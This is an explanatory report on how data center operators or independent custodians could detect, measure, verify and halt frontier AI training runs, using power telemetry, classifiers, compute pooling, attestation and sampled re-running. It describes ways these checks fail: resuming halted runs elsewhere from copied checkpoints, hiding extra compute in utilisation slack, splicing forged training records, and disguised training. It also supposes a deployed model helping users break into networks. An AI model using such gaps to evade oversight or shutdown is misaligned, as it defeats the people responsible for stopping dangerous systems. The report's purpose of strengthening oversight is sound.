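# Separating control of AI training computers from model developers as an independent means of halting them

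## What would it mean for someone other than the developer to hold the computers?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what current systems can do. A handful of companies build such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, and each needs an enormous number of specialised chips. The chips often sit in a data center run by a different company. The developer is the company that designs and trains a model and decides how people may use it. The operator is the company that runs the data center or cloud service. Because an operator can cut off the machines, AI governance researchers have asked whether operators, or some other party with control of the machines, could stop a dangerous model when its developer will not.

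### What runs on the machines

The chips are accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs, which do simple arithmetic very fast and in parallel. Several accelerators share one computer, called a node, and fast network links join thousands of nodes into a cluster. The data center supplies the cluster with electricity, cooling and a connection to the outside world.

The model is a very long list of numbers called weights. During a training run, the cluster feeds the model examples, measures how far its outputs miss the target, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for weeks or months. Engineers measure the size of a run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, or FLOP. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators for 90 days. Hardware breaks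 down regularly at that scale, so the training software periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and of the state of the run. After a crash, the run resumes from the last checkpoint. It can also resume from a copy in another building, if enough accelerators are free there.

Inference means running the trained model. It requires the model's weights but far fewer machines than training, and it can run in many places at once. Inference and training compete for the same fleet. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025 and split its compute that year roughly evenly between inference and research and development. Epoch AI had also found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training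 runs. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the schedule above would use only about 3 percent of such a fleet. Newer runs are presumably larger, but stopping one would still leave the developer with many working computers.

### Three ways to get compute

A developer can own its site, rent computers from a cloud provider, or put its own machines in somebody else's building (colocation). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), a rule about energy reporting, makes similar distinctions, defining "enterprise", "co-hosting" and "colocation" data centers by who manages what. In the table below, "scheduling software" means the programs that assign jobs to machines.

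| Arrangement | Building, power and cooling | Machines | Accounts and scheduling software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning the site (enterprise) | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Renting from a cloud (co-hosting) | Operator | Operator | Operator controls the accounts; the developer runs its own software, often with its own scheduler, on the machines it rents |
| Colocation | Operator | Developer | Developer |

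A developer that owns its site controls everything down to the circuit breakers. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab have this control through their parent companies. SpaceX has it too, and was training its Grok 5 model at its own Colossus II site in May 2026, according to a passage of its securities filing quoted in Willison (2026). The same passage describes SpaceX renting capacity at its two Colossus sites to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, has claimed a right to take that capacity back. SpaceX therefore develops one frontier model and operates computers for the developer of a competing one.

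Cloud partners own virtually all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI's main suppliers in 2026 were Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave; Anthropic's were Amazon and Google, with SpaceX and CoreWeave added that year. A cloud operator decides which accounts can reach which machines and can withdraw that access remotely, but the customer largely controls what happens inside the machines it rents. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to other companies' models through their own services, and Epoch AI notes that the developer may lack operational control over the computers involved. For that share of inference, the cloud company already has more control over the machines than the developer does.

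Colocation gives the operator less control over the computers. The operator sells space, security, network access, power and cooling, while the customer installs and manages the servers. *Activating the Colo Model* (2026), a guide to these leases by the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists the customer's continued control over its own equipment as an attraction. The operator can open a breaker or disconnect a cable, but it has no customer account to suspend on those servers and no software for singling out one job.

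In actual deals, it can be hard to tell who controls the computers. Anthropic is expanding with TPU systems in data centers that it gets through a company called Fluidstack. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, outside lenders have provided about $15.2 billion for the construction, and Google has promised conditional support if Fluidstack stops paying rent. The financier, guarantor, landlord and user are all different parties, and a list of owners would not show who can turn the machines off. The separation between developer and operator is also a business arrangement that developers can end. Anthropic may come to rely less on landlords, since Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that the company's filing for its stock market listing includes plans to set up its own data centers.

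Custody of compute means practical control over whether the machines run. A lender can have a claim on a data center, or an outside evaluator deep access to a model, without having that control. An independent custodian has it but neither builds the model nor profits from its success. Few of today's large operators would qualify. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google and Meta build frontier models themselves, and Microsoft and Amazon have close financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

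### Why take the switch away from the developer?

By the time a frontier model shows signs of danger, its developer has spent a great deal of money on it, expects to sell it, and worries that a rival will release something better. If the danger is real, much of the harm will fall on people outside the company. The signs will probably be ambiguous too. Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, raised this problem with Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, saying that people have to decide when to pull the lever, potentially before they have all the information. A developer who would rather carry on can easily explain away an ambiguous warning, even in good faith. The argument for separation is that whoever gains from continuing is a poor judge of whether to stop, so someone else should be able to call a halt.

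People inside the industry describe similar pressure. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, but the plan for slowing down in his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) expressly excludes halting training. After reading Anthropic's listing documents, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company will not slow the frontier on its own and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that even a company with a working kill switch would have little incentive to use it, because a shutdown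 would disrupt its operations and weaken its competitive position.

Amodei (2026) gives a developer's reply in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This assurance may well be sincere, but it comes from the party whose judgment is in question. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already asked why anyone should let the industry police itself when the company calling for restraint was winning the race and preparing to go public.

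A better objection is that the developer understands its model far better than a separate operator does. An operator who cannot tell a dangerous run from a harmless one may stop the wrong run, or never stop any. Amodei's proposal addresses this lack of outside knowledge with "embedded evaluators", outsiders with roughly an employee's access who would check safety practices and report incidents. They would see a lot, but his plan gives them no control over the machines, whereas an operator has that control but sees much less. The operator also earns money for as long as the machines run, so a separate company is not necessarily disinterested.

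### The operator as securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer

Heim and colleagues gave the first full statement of the operator's role in March 2024. Their model was the bank. Anti-money-laundering rules make banks keep records, check who their customers are and block illicit payments, and the paper proposed that operators do similar work for AI regulators. It named four capacities and judged how far operators could already exercise each of them:

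- A securer protects the weights, the algorithms and the training data from theft, with guards, access controls and firewalls. Combined with care on the customer's side, existing measures were probably good enough against opportunistic thieves, though not against expert attackers with money and patience.
- A record keeper stores high-level data on who used how much compute. Operators did this already, for billing among other reasons.
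- A verifier actively checks things: the customer's identity, whether a job is training or inference, how many operations it has consumed. All of this looked feasible for very large jobs. Checking which data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, was impossible without reading the customer's code or data.
- An enforcer limits or withdraws compute. Operators could easily cut off an entire account, and regularly did. Cutting off one particular model was another matter, since the operator would have to look inside the customer's work to find it.

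The enforcer role is the most relevant to a halt. Heim and colleagues deliberately separated it from the verifier role because a government might order a cutoff based on intelligence the operator never had, while a breach the operator found might call for a milder response, such as reducing compute until an investigation ends. They also found that the US government mostly lacked the power to order a halt. No explicit authority required an operator to stop a foreign customer from training a frontier model that might be misused later, and existing powers did not cover domestic developers. They warned that an operator and developer that were one firm or close partners would have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting".

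This operator assists a regulator. The paper encouraged it to enforce its own terms of service, but the scheme as a whole relies on a government to write the rules. An independent custodian that stops a run on its own judgment goes much further than anything Heim and colleagues proposed.

Progress on the four capacities has been uneven since then. Executive Order 14110, the American order the paper used as its case study, was in effect only from October 2023 to January 2025 (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). Researchers have kept working on record keeping and verification. For example, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) offers a new classifier for spotting training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that operators' existing data cover the core indicators a regulator would want, though each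 operator sees only its own machines and a customer can spread its work over several operators. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud providers log usage by identity and refuse large amounts of compute to unverified users.

Privacy has been the main obstacle. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites a think tank's view that know-your-customer rules, which would require cloud operators to identify their customers, conflict with privacy regulation. *Beyond Training* (2026) extends the operator's duties to inference and finds the conflict more severe there, because monitoring individual queries affects the users themselves.

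The enforcer has made the least progress. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), Congress has not enacted a federal regime for stopping AI systems, and state laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure but do not grant a power to interrupt. The AI Kill Switch Act, still in committee when Hall wrote in September 2026, would make developers responsible for maintaining a shutdown capability.

### The four jobs of a halt

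A halt stops a training run or a deployed model, temporarily or permanently. It requires noticing the danger, deciding to act, stopping the machines, and preventing a restart elsewhere. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that an off switch would fail unless people recognised the danger, identified the components involved, and interrupted them before the effects spread beyond reach.

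It is hard for an operator to notice that a model is dangerous because most of the evidence is in the model's behaviour, which the developer's staff see through test results and strange outputs. An operator that doesn't read the customer's data sees electricity use, network traffic and machine-hours. It can tell from these that a very large run is under way, but can learn little about whether the resulting model would deceive its users or attack other computers.

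Deciding whether to halt the computers means weighing the harm of a needless halt against the harm of waiting. At the price Anthropic pays SpaceX, one idle day costs about $41 million in rent alone. Shutting down a deployed model can also break services that depend on it, and one condition for a safe shutdown in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is that it must not create an even greater hazard. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies in place beforehand "have no prayer in a kill switch system".

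Stopping the computers is the easy part, as long as their locations are known. "You literally unplug a cable," Vermeer told Hall, though he called doing the same thing worldwide almost impossible. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) broadly agree in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rating controls at the level of the data center as technologically ready and controls inside the chips or in software as far from it. Nitzberg's suggestion is of the unready kind. Each chip would stop unless it received a message from the authorities every minute, so halting would require no action. Barnett and colleagues also separate limits on training from limits on inference and on post-training, the further training that developers give a model after its main run. A ban on new training runs does not affect copies of a dangerous model that are already in use.

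A single operator can't prevent a stopped training run from being restarted elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, rents computers from Oracle, Microsoft and CoreWeave. If Oracle stopped a run, OpenAI could resume it at either of the other two once it freed enough machines there, provided it had already copied over a recent checkpoint. Barnett and colleagues rate the security of model weights as needing significant work, and they doubt that anyone could shut down a system that had spread widely onto personal computers. Even if a model stays inside data centers, several companies may hold it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all serve Anthropic's models to customers, so taking one of those models fully offline would require action by all three and by every operator that hosts Anthropic's own service.

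## What can an operator see of a training run without reading the customer's data?

Heim and colleagues judged that operators could recognise and measure very large training runs using data they routinely collect to bill customers correctly, keep the machines working and catch fraud. They interviewed six operators and read the privacy policies of large and small ones. The data doesn't include the customer's code, training examples or model settings, which operators normally can't inspect or keep.

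### What the operator already records

The table draws mainly on their account of a large run.

| Record | Frontier training run | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity | One of the few companies that build frontier models | Any company that offers a model to users, including those few |
| Number and type of accelerators | Tens of thousands of top-end chips on one fast network | Smaller groups of machines, often in several places |
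| Hours of use | Continuous for weeks or months | Varies with users' demand |
| Power draw | High and steady from hour to hour, with a dip about once a second | Irregular |
| Traffic between machines | Heavy, in regular bursts across the whole cluster | Mostly within small groups of machines |
| Traffic to the outside | Very little | A constant flow of requests and answers |

An operator can use identity and billing records to rule out almost all customers, because only a handful can pay for tens of thousands of linked accelerators. A customer would also find it very hard to falsify the count of machine-hours. But a frontier developer rents machines both to train models and to serve them, and these records don't show which of the two a given machine is doing at the moment.

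Power draw is more informative. In each training step, thousands of accelerators each process a share of the examples, then stop to exchange their corrections to the weights, because none can start the next step without the combined update. Power is high during the arithmetic and lower during the exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts this cycle at about a second. A server that answers users has no such fixed rhythm, because it adds and drops requests at every step.

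When power draw is averaged over an hour, the dips disappear and a training run looks like a constant load. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes thousands of accelerators running at or near their rated power for several days to several months. The difference between training and inference also affects how many servers an operator can safely put on one power supply. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which training left about 3 percent spare capacity, because all the machines peak together, while inference left about 21 percent.

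The same exchange of corrections appears at the network switches as bursts of traffic across the whole cluster. The internet connection carries almost no traffic during training, because the training data is already inside the cluster. A model that serves the public uses that connection all the time.

A colocation landlord can monitor only a tenant's power meter and its cable to the outside world. Nvidia's recent Vera Rubin racks hold 72 accelerators and draw 190 to 230 kilowatts each, so 100,000 such accelerators would need roughly 260 to 320 megawatts. Any landlord would notice a tenant of that size, even if the meter didn't show what the tenant was computing.

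### How well can software tell training from inference?

Workload classification means inferring from outward signs what kind of job a machine is running. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* reports the broadest recent test. The researchers took nine readings that Nvidia's chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second. They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centers, and included unrelated work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier, a random forest, combined the outputs of many decision trees and was right 98.2 percent of the time. On undisguised work, it was over 99 percent accurate on GPU models absent from its training data.

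The classifier also mistook other work for training 3.06 percent of the time. That is about 31 false alarms in every 1,000 checks of such work, and a large operator would make many checks. Heim and colleagues had already worried that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They suggested asking customers to declare what they were running, and following up by hand where the software was unsure.

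Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured from outside the chip, with a current probe clamped around the power cable of a single H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces while it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were new to it. Training is recognizable mostly from the last part of each step, when the chip applies the corrections to the weights. Memory speed limits this part, so the chip does less arithmetic and its current briefly drops. Inference has no such phase. In both studies, detection became much less reliable in the hardest cases, when the researchers deliberately disguised the training.

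An operator can also check whether a machine is doing what its user says it is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current of one H200 during permitted work (inference and idling) and, without using any examples of training, built a monitor that flagged departures from that pattern. It caught all 188 bursts of training on the test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

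One false alarm in a working day is excellent for one chip, but 100,000 chips with equally good monitors would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. An operator would probably have to wait until thousands of machines raised the alarm together, which a big training run would cause them to do. Keeping the description of permitted work up to date may be harder. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm almost the whole time the chip idled. A customer that often changes its software could cause false alarms in the same way without meaning any harm.

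A colocation landlord can't attach anything to the customer's chips, so the relevant test is the one Kimpson and colleagues ran on the power supply of a whole facility. They searched five-minute recordings for the once-a-second rhythm and caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A meter that takes two readings a second is enough. However, their data center was simulated, and because the method detects only the rhythm, other work with a similar cycle would also trigger it.

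All of these tests were far smaller than a frontier run. The machines in the telemetry study had at most eight GPUs, and Kimpson's model had 168 million weights. Training may well be easier to recognise at larger scale, since the telemetry study found it easier to recognise on several GPUs than on one. But a real cluster runs a messier mix of jobs than researchers choose for a test, which could make recognition harder.

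Most of this research also assumes that a regulator is monitoring an operator it doesn't trust, and much of the difficulty is that the operator could forge the chips' readings. An operator monitoring its own customer is in a better position if it controls the software that collects the readings. If the customer controls that software, the operator needs an outside meter.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may become unreliable as the two kinds of work converge. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Much of the computing is then inference, although its purpose is training.

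An operator hardly needs a classifier to know that customers like OpenAI or Anthropic train models. A classifier would be more useful after a developer had promised to stop training but kept serving its existing models, because the operator could then check the promise without cutting off users.

### Counting the operations

The operator can also estimate how big a run is:

total FLOP = accelerators × peak speed × utilisation × time

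Peak speed is the number of operations per second that one accelerator could do if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the share of that speed it actually reaches, which is well below 100 percent because chips wait for data and for one another. Take 100,000 accelerators with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40 percent utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

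The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP while it was in force, and California adopted the same figure in its 2025 law on frontier models. The run in the example is 31 times the European threshold and three times the American one. It would pass the first in less than three days and the second in about 29. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* reports that Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 H100s. By the same arithmetic, those chips would need about 18 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and six months to reach 10²⁶.

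The operator knows two of the four inputs, the number of accelerators and the time, from its billing records. The manufacturer's data sheet gives peak speed, but this depends on the number format, which the operator may not know. Nvidia's A100, for example, can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers. Utilisation is usually a guess. Heim and colleagues assumed 34 percent in their estimate of 60,000 H100s for 90 days. At that utilisation and a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the formula gives 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. An error of about a factor of two matters for a run close to a threshold, but not for one 30 times over it.

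The chips' counts of instructions and of data moving in and out of memory can improve the guess. The "GPU utilisation" figure that Nvidia's chips report is unsuitable because it shows how much of the time a chip is busy, not how close it gets to its peak. Power readings are a poor substitute. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that power readings alone put only a loose limit on how much computing could have taken place.

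Large customers pose a bigger problem, because bills give only a ceiling on a customer's total computation, which the customer may have divided among hundreds of experiments. OpenAI's fleet of 1.74 million H100-equivalents could do about 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, more than 50 times the American threshold, but an operator can infer almost nothing about any single run from that total. To learn more, the operator has to look at which machines constantly exchange data, because those are probably working on the same job.

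If the developer declared the model's size and the amount of training data, the operator could estimate how much computation the run should need. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or piece of a word, in the training data. A model with a trillion weights and 50 trillion tokens would need about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the total in the example. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and then only those count. If the developer declared a model a tenth of that size but the machines ran at full power for 90 days, the operator would have good reason to ask what else the machines were doing.

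### Why size is a weak sign of danger

Regulators like compute thresholds because an outsider can measure compute during a run, and because new abilities and risks tend to appear first in the models trained with the most compute. A threshold also spares nearly all customers from scrutiny. It is therefore a reasonable way to decide which customers to examine, but much worse for deciding which ones to stop.

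Two training runs of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP can produce very different models, depending on the data, the design and the skill of the engineers, and a run may also fail. The operator can't tell a run's purpose from its total compute either. Executive Order 14110 had separate reporting rules for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, because of fears about biological weapons. A run on DNA may use power in much the same way as a run on novels, so to tell them apart the operator would have to read the data or rely on confidential computing, in which the hardware provides evidence about work that stays encrypted.

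A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that pace, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 10²⁵ in a little over two years. If regulators leave the threshold alone, it will miss increasingly capable models, but if they keep lowering it, it will cover more and more ordinary customers. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* recommends that operators also monitor use below the threshold so that governments notice new trends early.

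Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even proving a model used fewer than a set number of operations doesn't show whether that limit addresses the danger people are worried about.

The weakness is most obvious with a model that does harm only once people use it. Suppose a model passes its developer's tests and then, months later, starts helping its users break into company networks. The operator that trained it would have recorded a large run that ended on schedule. The operator that serves it can estimate how many copies are running and how fast they work, which gives some indication of how far the harm could spread. But the model does about the same arithmetic for each token whatever the text contains, so the operator's measurements would look nearly the same for an exploit and a recipe of equal length.

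The break-ins may not pass through the operator's network, because the model sends text to a program that makes the connections, and that program often runs on someone else's computer. If it runs on the operator's computers, ordinary security monitoring might catch the break-ins. Otherwise the operator will probably hear about them from a victim, a journalist or the police. Its records could then help trace which customer ran what and when, but only after the harm has begun.

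More sensitive instruments could reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp list earlier attacks in which researchers recovered a model's design, and even users' text, from physical signals. But an operator that measured in such detail would in effect be reading the customer's data.

### Pooling the records of several operators

When a developer spreads a run across several operators, each operator sees only its own share. The obvious remedy is for the operators to pool their records. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggested that operators share information to identify customers who buy from several of them, and Heim and colleagues wanted the reports in a standard form for the same reason.

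Seferis and Fist propose a way to add up each customer's jobs across operators. Each operator would report its larger jobs to a central body, identifying customers by number rather than name. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, they suggest counting jobs of about 10²⁴ FLOP or more. The central body would total each customer's jobs over different periods and mark the customer for inspection if a total passed the threshold. It would pay particular attention to jobs at different sites that exchange a lot of data. It would also track how fast each customer was using compute, so that it could act before the total reached the threshold. The aim is that nobody could train a frontier model unnoticed in less than three or four years.

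Seferis and Fist conclude that this is probably feasible, since operators already collect most of the data and fewer than ten of them can host a frontier run. OpenAI and Anthropic alone have six main suppliers between them. However, the argument rests on assumptions and has not been tested on real records, and they accept that progress in distributed training could weaken it. The speed limit might also catch more customers than they expect. Anyone who could do 10²⁶ FLOP in three years would exceed it, and about 2,600 of the accelerators in the example above would be enough. Quite a few companies with no frontier model probably rent that many. Seferis and Fist would rather inspect too often than miss a run, which is reasonable if inspections are cheap and rare.

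The scheme also depends on know-your-customer rules and on governments in America, Europe and China agreeing to take part. Seferis and Fist consider the politics harder than the technology. They suggest that operators could start by exchanging records among themselves, but then Google, for example, would learn how fast rival developers were expanding. It would be safer for a regulator or some other central body to hold the records.

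For the largest developers, changes in the pooled totals would be more informative than the totals themselves. If a developer resumed a halted run at a second operator, that operator would probably see nothing odd in its own records. Someone with both operators' records could at least ask whether the run had moved.

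## Can an operator check a model without learning the developer's secrets?

An operator can tell how large a run is from bills and power meters, but someone has to examine the model itself to find out what it can do. Developers have good reason to refuse, because whoever copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it, and some operators, such as Google and SpaceX, compete with the developers they host. On ordinary machines, little besides a contract and the operator's own access rules prevents such copying. Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the weights, the users' prompts and the model's answers sit unencrypted in the host computer's memory, where anyone with high enough privileges or physical access can read them.

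Encryption protects the developer's secrets but leaves the operator little to check. An operator that can't read the weights can't test them or confirm that the developer is training the model it described. Nvidia's chips also switch off detailed profiling in their encrypted mode, because the profiler could leak protected data. Baker and colleagues add that a device tapping the network would record only encrypted traffic unless the developer shared the key. Power draw stays about the same, so the operator should still be able to tell training from inference by reading power use, but nothing more specific.

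The proposed way out is to let an agreed program examine the secret data inside sealed hardware and release only the answer.

### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the machine, often called an enclave. The processor holds the keys, and the operator's software never gets them. A GPU with the same feature also protects the model's computations, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips encrypt the links between GPUs as well. The older H100 doesn't encrypt its memory or its direct links to other GPUs, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025).

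A developer far from the data center needs to know that the protection is on, and that the enclave is running the agreed program rather than one that copies the weights. Attestation provides this evidence:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip and keeps the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads.
3. An outsider sends the chip a random number. The chip signs a report that contains the fingerprint and the number, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
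4. The outsider checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed program.
5. If both are right, the developer sends its weights in a form that only this enclave can decrypt.

*BOLT* (2025) describes the built-in key and random challenge as the general procedure for accelerators. *C8s* (2026) explains that on a machine with Nvidia GPUs, trust starts from the CPU, and the machine combines the CPU's report with the GPU's.

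Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it can be trusted, so both sides have to read its code beforehand or rely on somebody who has. The start-up report also doesn't cover material loaded into the enclave later, such as the weights, so the program has to fingerprint that material and include the result in another signed report.

Some of this technology is already on sale. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in an enclave and lets anyone check which versions of the model and software Microsoft has approved. The paper also mentions a similar design that Anthropic published. But *Beyond Training* found that none of the four AI vendors it examined offered Nvidia's confidential computing through their APIs, the interfaces that other companies' programs use to reach a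 model.

### Committing to a training run and re-running samples

To check months of training afterward, a verifier needs records that the developer can't change without being detected. Cryptographic hashing can provide them by turning a file of any size into a short string, called a hash. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly build another file with the same hash or reconstruct the file from it. If the developer gives the operator the hash of each checkpoint during training, the operator learns nothing about the model but can later tell whether a checkpoint is the original. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a prototype training platform that records and signs hashes during training, so that a verifier can detect later tampering.

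A developer could still commit to a false record from the start. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) therefore proposes repeating some of the training. Repeating all of it would cost as much as the original run, so the verifier takes random segments between checkpoints:

1. The developer commits to hashes of its code, its training data in order, and its checkpoints W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on.
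2. The verifier picks a segment, say from W₄₁₂ to W₄₁₃, and the developer supplies W₄₁₂, the code and the data for that segment.
3. The verifier checks these files against the hashes and repeats the training, which produces a new checkpoint, W′₄₁₃.
4. The verifier compares W′₄₁₃ with the developer's W₄₁₃.

The recomputed result may not match the recorded one exactly. Computers round numbers, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and GPUs don't always add them in the same order. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) allows a small difference and treats any larger one as significant evidence of a forged record.

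If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier re-runs n of them, the chance of missing every false one is about

(1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the segments are false, the chance that 60 random re-runs miss all of them is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent. If the run had 1,000 segments, 60 re-runs would take 6 percent of the original computation. For a run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that is about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. Shorter segments would reduce the computation needed for the check, but the developer would have to store more checkpoints.

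Sampling works badly when the forgery is in one place. A developer could join the records of two real runs, leaving a single false segment at the seam, and re-running 60 of 1,000 segments would find it only 6 percent of the time. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* adds tests that need less computation for this reason. One looks for abrupt jumps in the weights. Another checks whether a checkpoint fits the latest data in its claimed training record unusually well, since a model usually fits recent data best. Baker and colleagues point out that these defences have had only limited testing. A further defence, putting the training data in a verifiably random order, doesn't work when the model generates its own data as it learns, which is common in reinforcement learning.

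Re-running also needs the real weights and data, so the developer will care a great deal about where it happens. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, suggests a neutral data center that both sides oversee, a design taken from *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). Baker and colleagues describe a similar site, where the verifier supplies and runs the chips while the developer's side guards the exits and limits how much information leaves. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the operator keeps a register of what its chips did. The neutral site would ideally report only whether the declared work was correct, but the paper warns that practical security problems could make this difficult.

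### The July 2025 verification scheme

Baker and colleagues combined these methods in July 2025 into a scheme for checking international agreements on AI. The scheme is meant to confirm that work took place as declared, that the models, data and code have the required properties, that known data centers did no undeclared large-scale work, and that no hidden data centers exist. It would use six layers of evidence that are largely independent of one another.

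| Layer | How it would work | State of development in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Confidential computing exists; complete records that a cheat can't suppress do not |
| Network taps | Devices sample the traffic between machines and compare it with the declared work | Nobody has solved the analysis; the strongest taps need redesigned hardware |
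| Power meters and other sensors, with sampled re-running | Measured use of the chips has to add up to the declared work | Could work with existing chips, but needs new sensors, trusted sites and better tests for forgery |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Ready to set up |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready to set up |
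| National intelligence | Governments gather evidence themselves | Already in use for other purposes |

The layers that rely on people need little new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini, so hiding a large violation would require many people to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce the number of people involved.

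They give no date for the technical layers, and expect that determined cheats could get around these layers until research makes substantial progress. Most of the problems on their list were receiving little or no work in early 2025. Funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of devices and announced another $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for related hardware. Replacing insecure chips would cost far more. Baker and colleagues put the price of four million new H100s at $120 billion. Harack wrote in April 2026 that the first steps were possible with existing technology and that a more robust system would take "a few years".

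The scheme is designed for the hardest case, in which a government conceals violations with the help of its chip makers, operators and developers. A custodian that distrusts only one developer has an easier task, because it knows which machines are in its building and can probably trust the company that made them.

Even so, a custodian would have trouble ruling out a second, undeclared run in its own building. It could total the chip-hours and subtract what the declared work should have needed, but it would have to estimate utilisation to do so. In the earlier example of 100,000 accelerators running for 90 days, if the custodian assumed 40 percent utilisation and the developer reached 50, the developer could complete the declared run and hide another 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly eight times the European threshold. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming high efficiency, but then an honest developer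 with slower software might be unable to account for all its chip-hours.

### Testing a model in a sealed environment

Re-running shows how a developer made a model. Somebody still has to test whether the model is dangerous, and the tests may be secret too. Harack gives the example of a test about biological weapons, whose questions may contain dangerous knowledge. A developer who knew the questions could also train the model to pass the test.

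In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system that tests a model inside a secure enclave, for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. Both first check the enclave's attestation. The developer then sends the model's weights, and the auditor sends the test program and questions, all encrypted. The enclave runs the test, releases one overall result, and signs a report linking that result to the hashes of the model and the test. When the model goes into service, another enclave checks its hash against the report, refuses to load a different model, and gives users proof of which model answered them.

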